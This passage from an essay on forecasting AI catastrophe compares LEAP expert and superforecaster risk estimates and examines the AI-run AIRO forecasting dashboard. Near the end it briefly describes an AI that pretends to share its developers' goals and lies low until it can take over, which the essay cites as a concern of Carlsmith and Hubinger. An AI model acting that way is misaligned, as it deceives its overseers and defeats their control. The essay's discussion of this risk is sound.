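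The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who had predicted tough government action within weeks would have been broadly right but received no credit. Precise wording makes it possible to score a forecast, but it can also make the score depend on a detail that few people care about. Disputes over a forecast of "human disempowerment" would be much harder to settle.

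### Should these errors change anyone's p(doom)?

Someone who was badly wrong about the speed of AI progress should reconsider any belief that depends on it. LEAP can be used to estimate how much the speed of progress affects risk forecasts, because its panel forecast risk under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The figures below are median expert probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

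| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

If these were the only two scenarios and one person held all the median estimates, the 5% estimate for 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, because 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%. Doubling that chance to 75% would raise the estimate to 8%. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 10%, which is still well below Amodei's estimate and far below Irving's.

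The rest of the disagreement is about what very capable AI will do, and a mathematics medal is weak evidence about that. People whose p(doom) is low because they expected AI to stay weak until 2100 have a strong reason to raise it, but those who always expected AI to advance quickly and think people will keep control of it have much less reason.

It is also unclear how many mistakes the forecasters made. If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, and one person had held the superforecasters' probabilities, the chance of all four happening would have been

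0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence against that person's view of AI. But the four results were closely related, since the same advances in language models helped with all of them. If the Olympiad medal had guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would have been 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That would still be a bad miss, but a good forecaster will occasionally make one.

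The comparison between the groups also depends on whether the four results are independent. If they are, the experts' forecasts fit better by a factor of about 65, the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave to the combined outcome. If the four count as a single result, the factor is about two and a half, based on average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. The AI experts in the tournament were also the more worried group, so the better fit is some reason to give their 3% more weight than the superforecasters' 0.38%, though nobody knows how much more.

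Scott Alexander describes a similar split among forecasting specialists. Some think people made one large error, underestimating AI between 2022 and 2026, and expect later forecasts to be better. Others suspect that the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the present case. In AI, people have done better by trusting a big idea, such as scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data.

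If the usual method fails for AI, the low estimates from superforecasters lose much of their support, because they became superforecasters by using that method. That wouldn't make the high estimates right. Alexander notes that trusting big ideas usually fails, and a big idea that correctly predicted test scores could still be wrong about whether AI systems will seek power.

### Forecasts made by AI models

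In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models estimate the risks from AI. The institute uses the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median of the four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models repeat this process every week, so the estimates can change with the news.

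The launch forecasts date from 10 September. They use a similar definition of catastrophe to LEAP's, the death of at least 10% of humanity.

| By the end of | AI catastrophe: AIRO | AI catastrophe: LEAP experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not given |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

About two weeks after the launch, Harford gave the AI figure for 2050 as under 5%. A weekly update may explain the difference, although the figure he gave for all causes was 8.5%, the same as at the launch.

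For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. A different choice of models could therefore change the result noticeably. None of these numbers is a p(doom) as most people use the term, because a catastrophe could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive, and a peaceful but permanent loss of human control wouldn't count as one. AIRO forecasts human disempowerment separately.

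The institute trusts the models mainly because of their forecasting record. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. AI has done less well in other contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that the site's best human forecasters were still beating individual AI forecasters in May. Alexander adds that the most accurate AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, and that general models like those in AIRO are about six months behind.

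Even a model that matches the best human forecasters has the same problem, since its record comes from questions that closed soon after it answered them. The models may also repeat human opinions more than they test them. They learned from human writing, including years of argument about p(doom), and they can find LEAP's forecasts by searching the web. Two companies built all four models, and both have an interest in how dangerous people think AI is. The numbers could still be right, but agreement among these four models is much weaker evidence than agreement among four people who reached the same answer independently.

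AI models make some new tests possible. In September, AIRO's models predicted that the highest score on the Epoch index would be 176 on 10 March 2027. Each model also estimated the risk if AI advances faster than that, at the 75th percentile of that model's predictions. In that case, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Anyone can check the index in March and see whether the weekly forecasts have moved as predicted. That would test whether the forecasts are consistent, but not whether 0.67% is right.

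Policymakers need forecasts of what their own actions would change, as Yudkowsky argued. About a year before Alexander's post, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now studying this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one decision, play on many times and count how often each outcome occurs, to see what the decision caused. Nobody can do this with real history, because each government either signs a treaty or doesn't. Skill at predicting a game may not carry over to AI policy, but the researchers could at least learn how much harder conditional questions are than ordinary ones.

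Long-term forecasts are the hardest to test, since no researcher wants to wait 50 years for a result. Alexander knows of one study of 25-year forecasts, and it tested only human forecasters. His ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to predict them. Researchers could then score thousands of long-range forecasts without waiting, but all of them would be about a period that humanity survived.

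### From small disasters to large ones

AIRO also forecasts much smaller losses, starting at around a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Harford considers this an advantage because people can observe small losses, which "might well tell us something about larger risks". If AI incidents killed thousands of people every year, a forecaster who had expected almost no deaths would also lose credibility about bigger disasters.

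LEAP asked a question of this kind about a single event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if it happened at all, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031, which readers will be able to compare with events within a few years.

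Extending the results to catastrophe, like titotal's extrapolation from terrorist attacks, requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, almost six tenfold steps above a thousand. If disasters become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the largest are about 650 times rarer than the smallest; if they become ten times rarer, the largest are about 800,000 times rarer. A few years of incidents near the bottom of the scale would hardly help determine which rate is right.

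AIRO also counts $220 billion in damage the same as 100,000 deaths, so a cyberattack that shut down banks without killing anyone could reach that level. A model might become very good at forecasting financial damage without getting any better at forecasting how AI could kill people.

Small and large disasters may also have different causes. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Carlsmith and Hubinger worry mainly about systems that pursue goals of their own. An AI pretending to share its developers' goals would have a reason to cause no trouble until it was strong enough to win. A decade with no accidents, or with many caused by faulty software, would therefore be little evidence about whether such a takeover was coming.

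Small disasters could make large ones less likely. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a deadly AI accident in 2029 should raise forecasts of further accidents and might lower forecasts of extinction. Someone else could treat the same accident as proof that developers can't control their systems, and raise both forecasts. A forecaster who wants others to learn from the accident would have to write down beforehand which way it should move their p(doom), and by how much.
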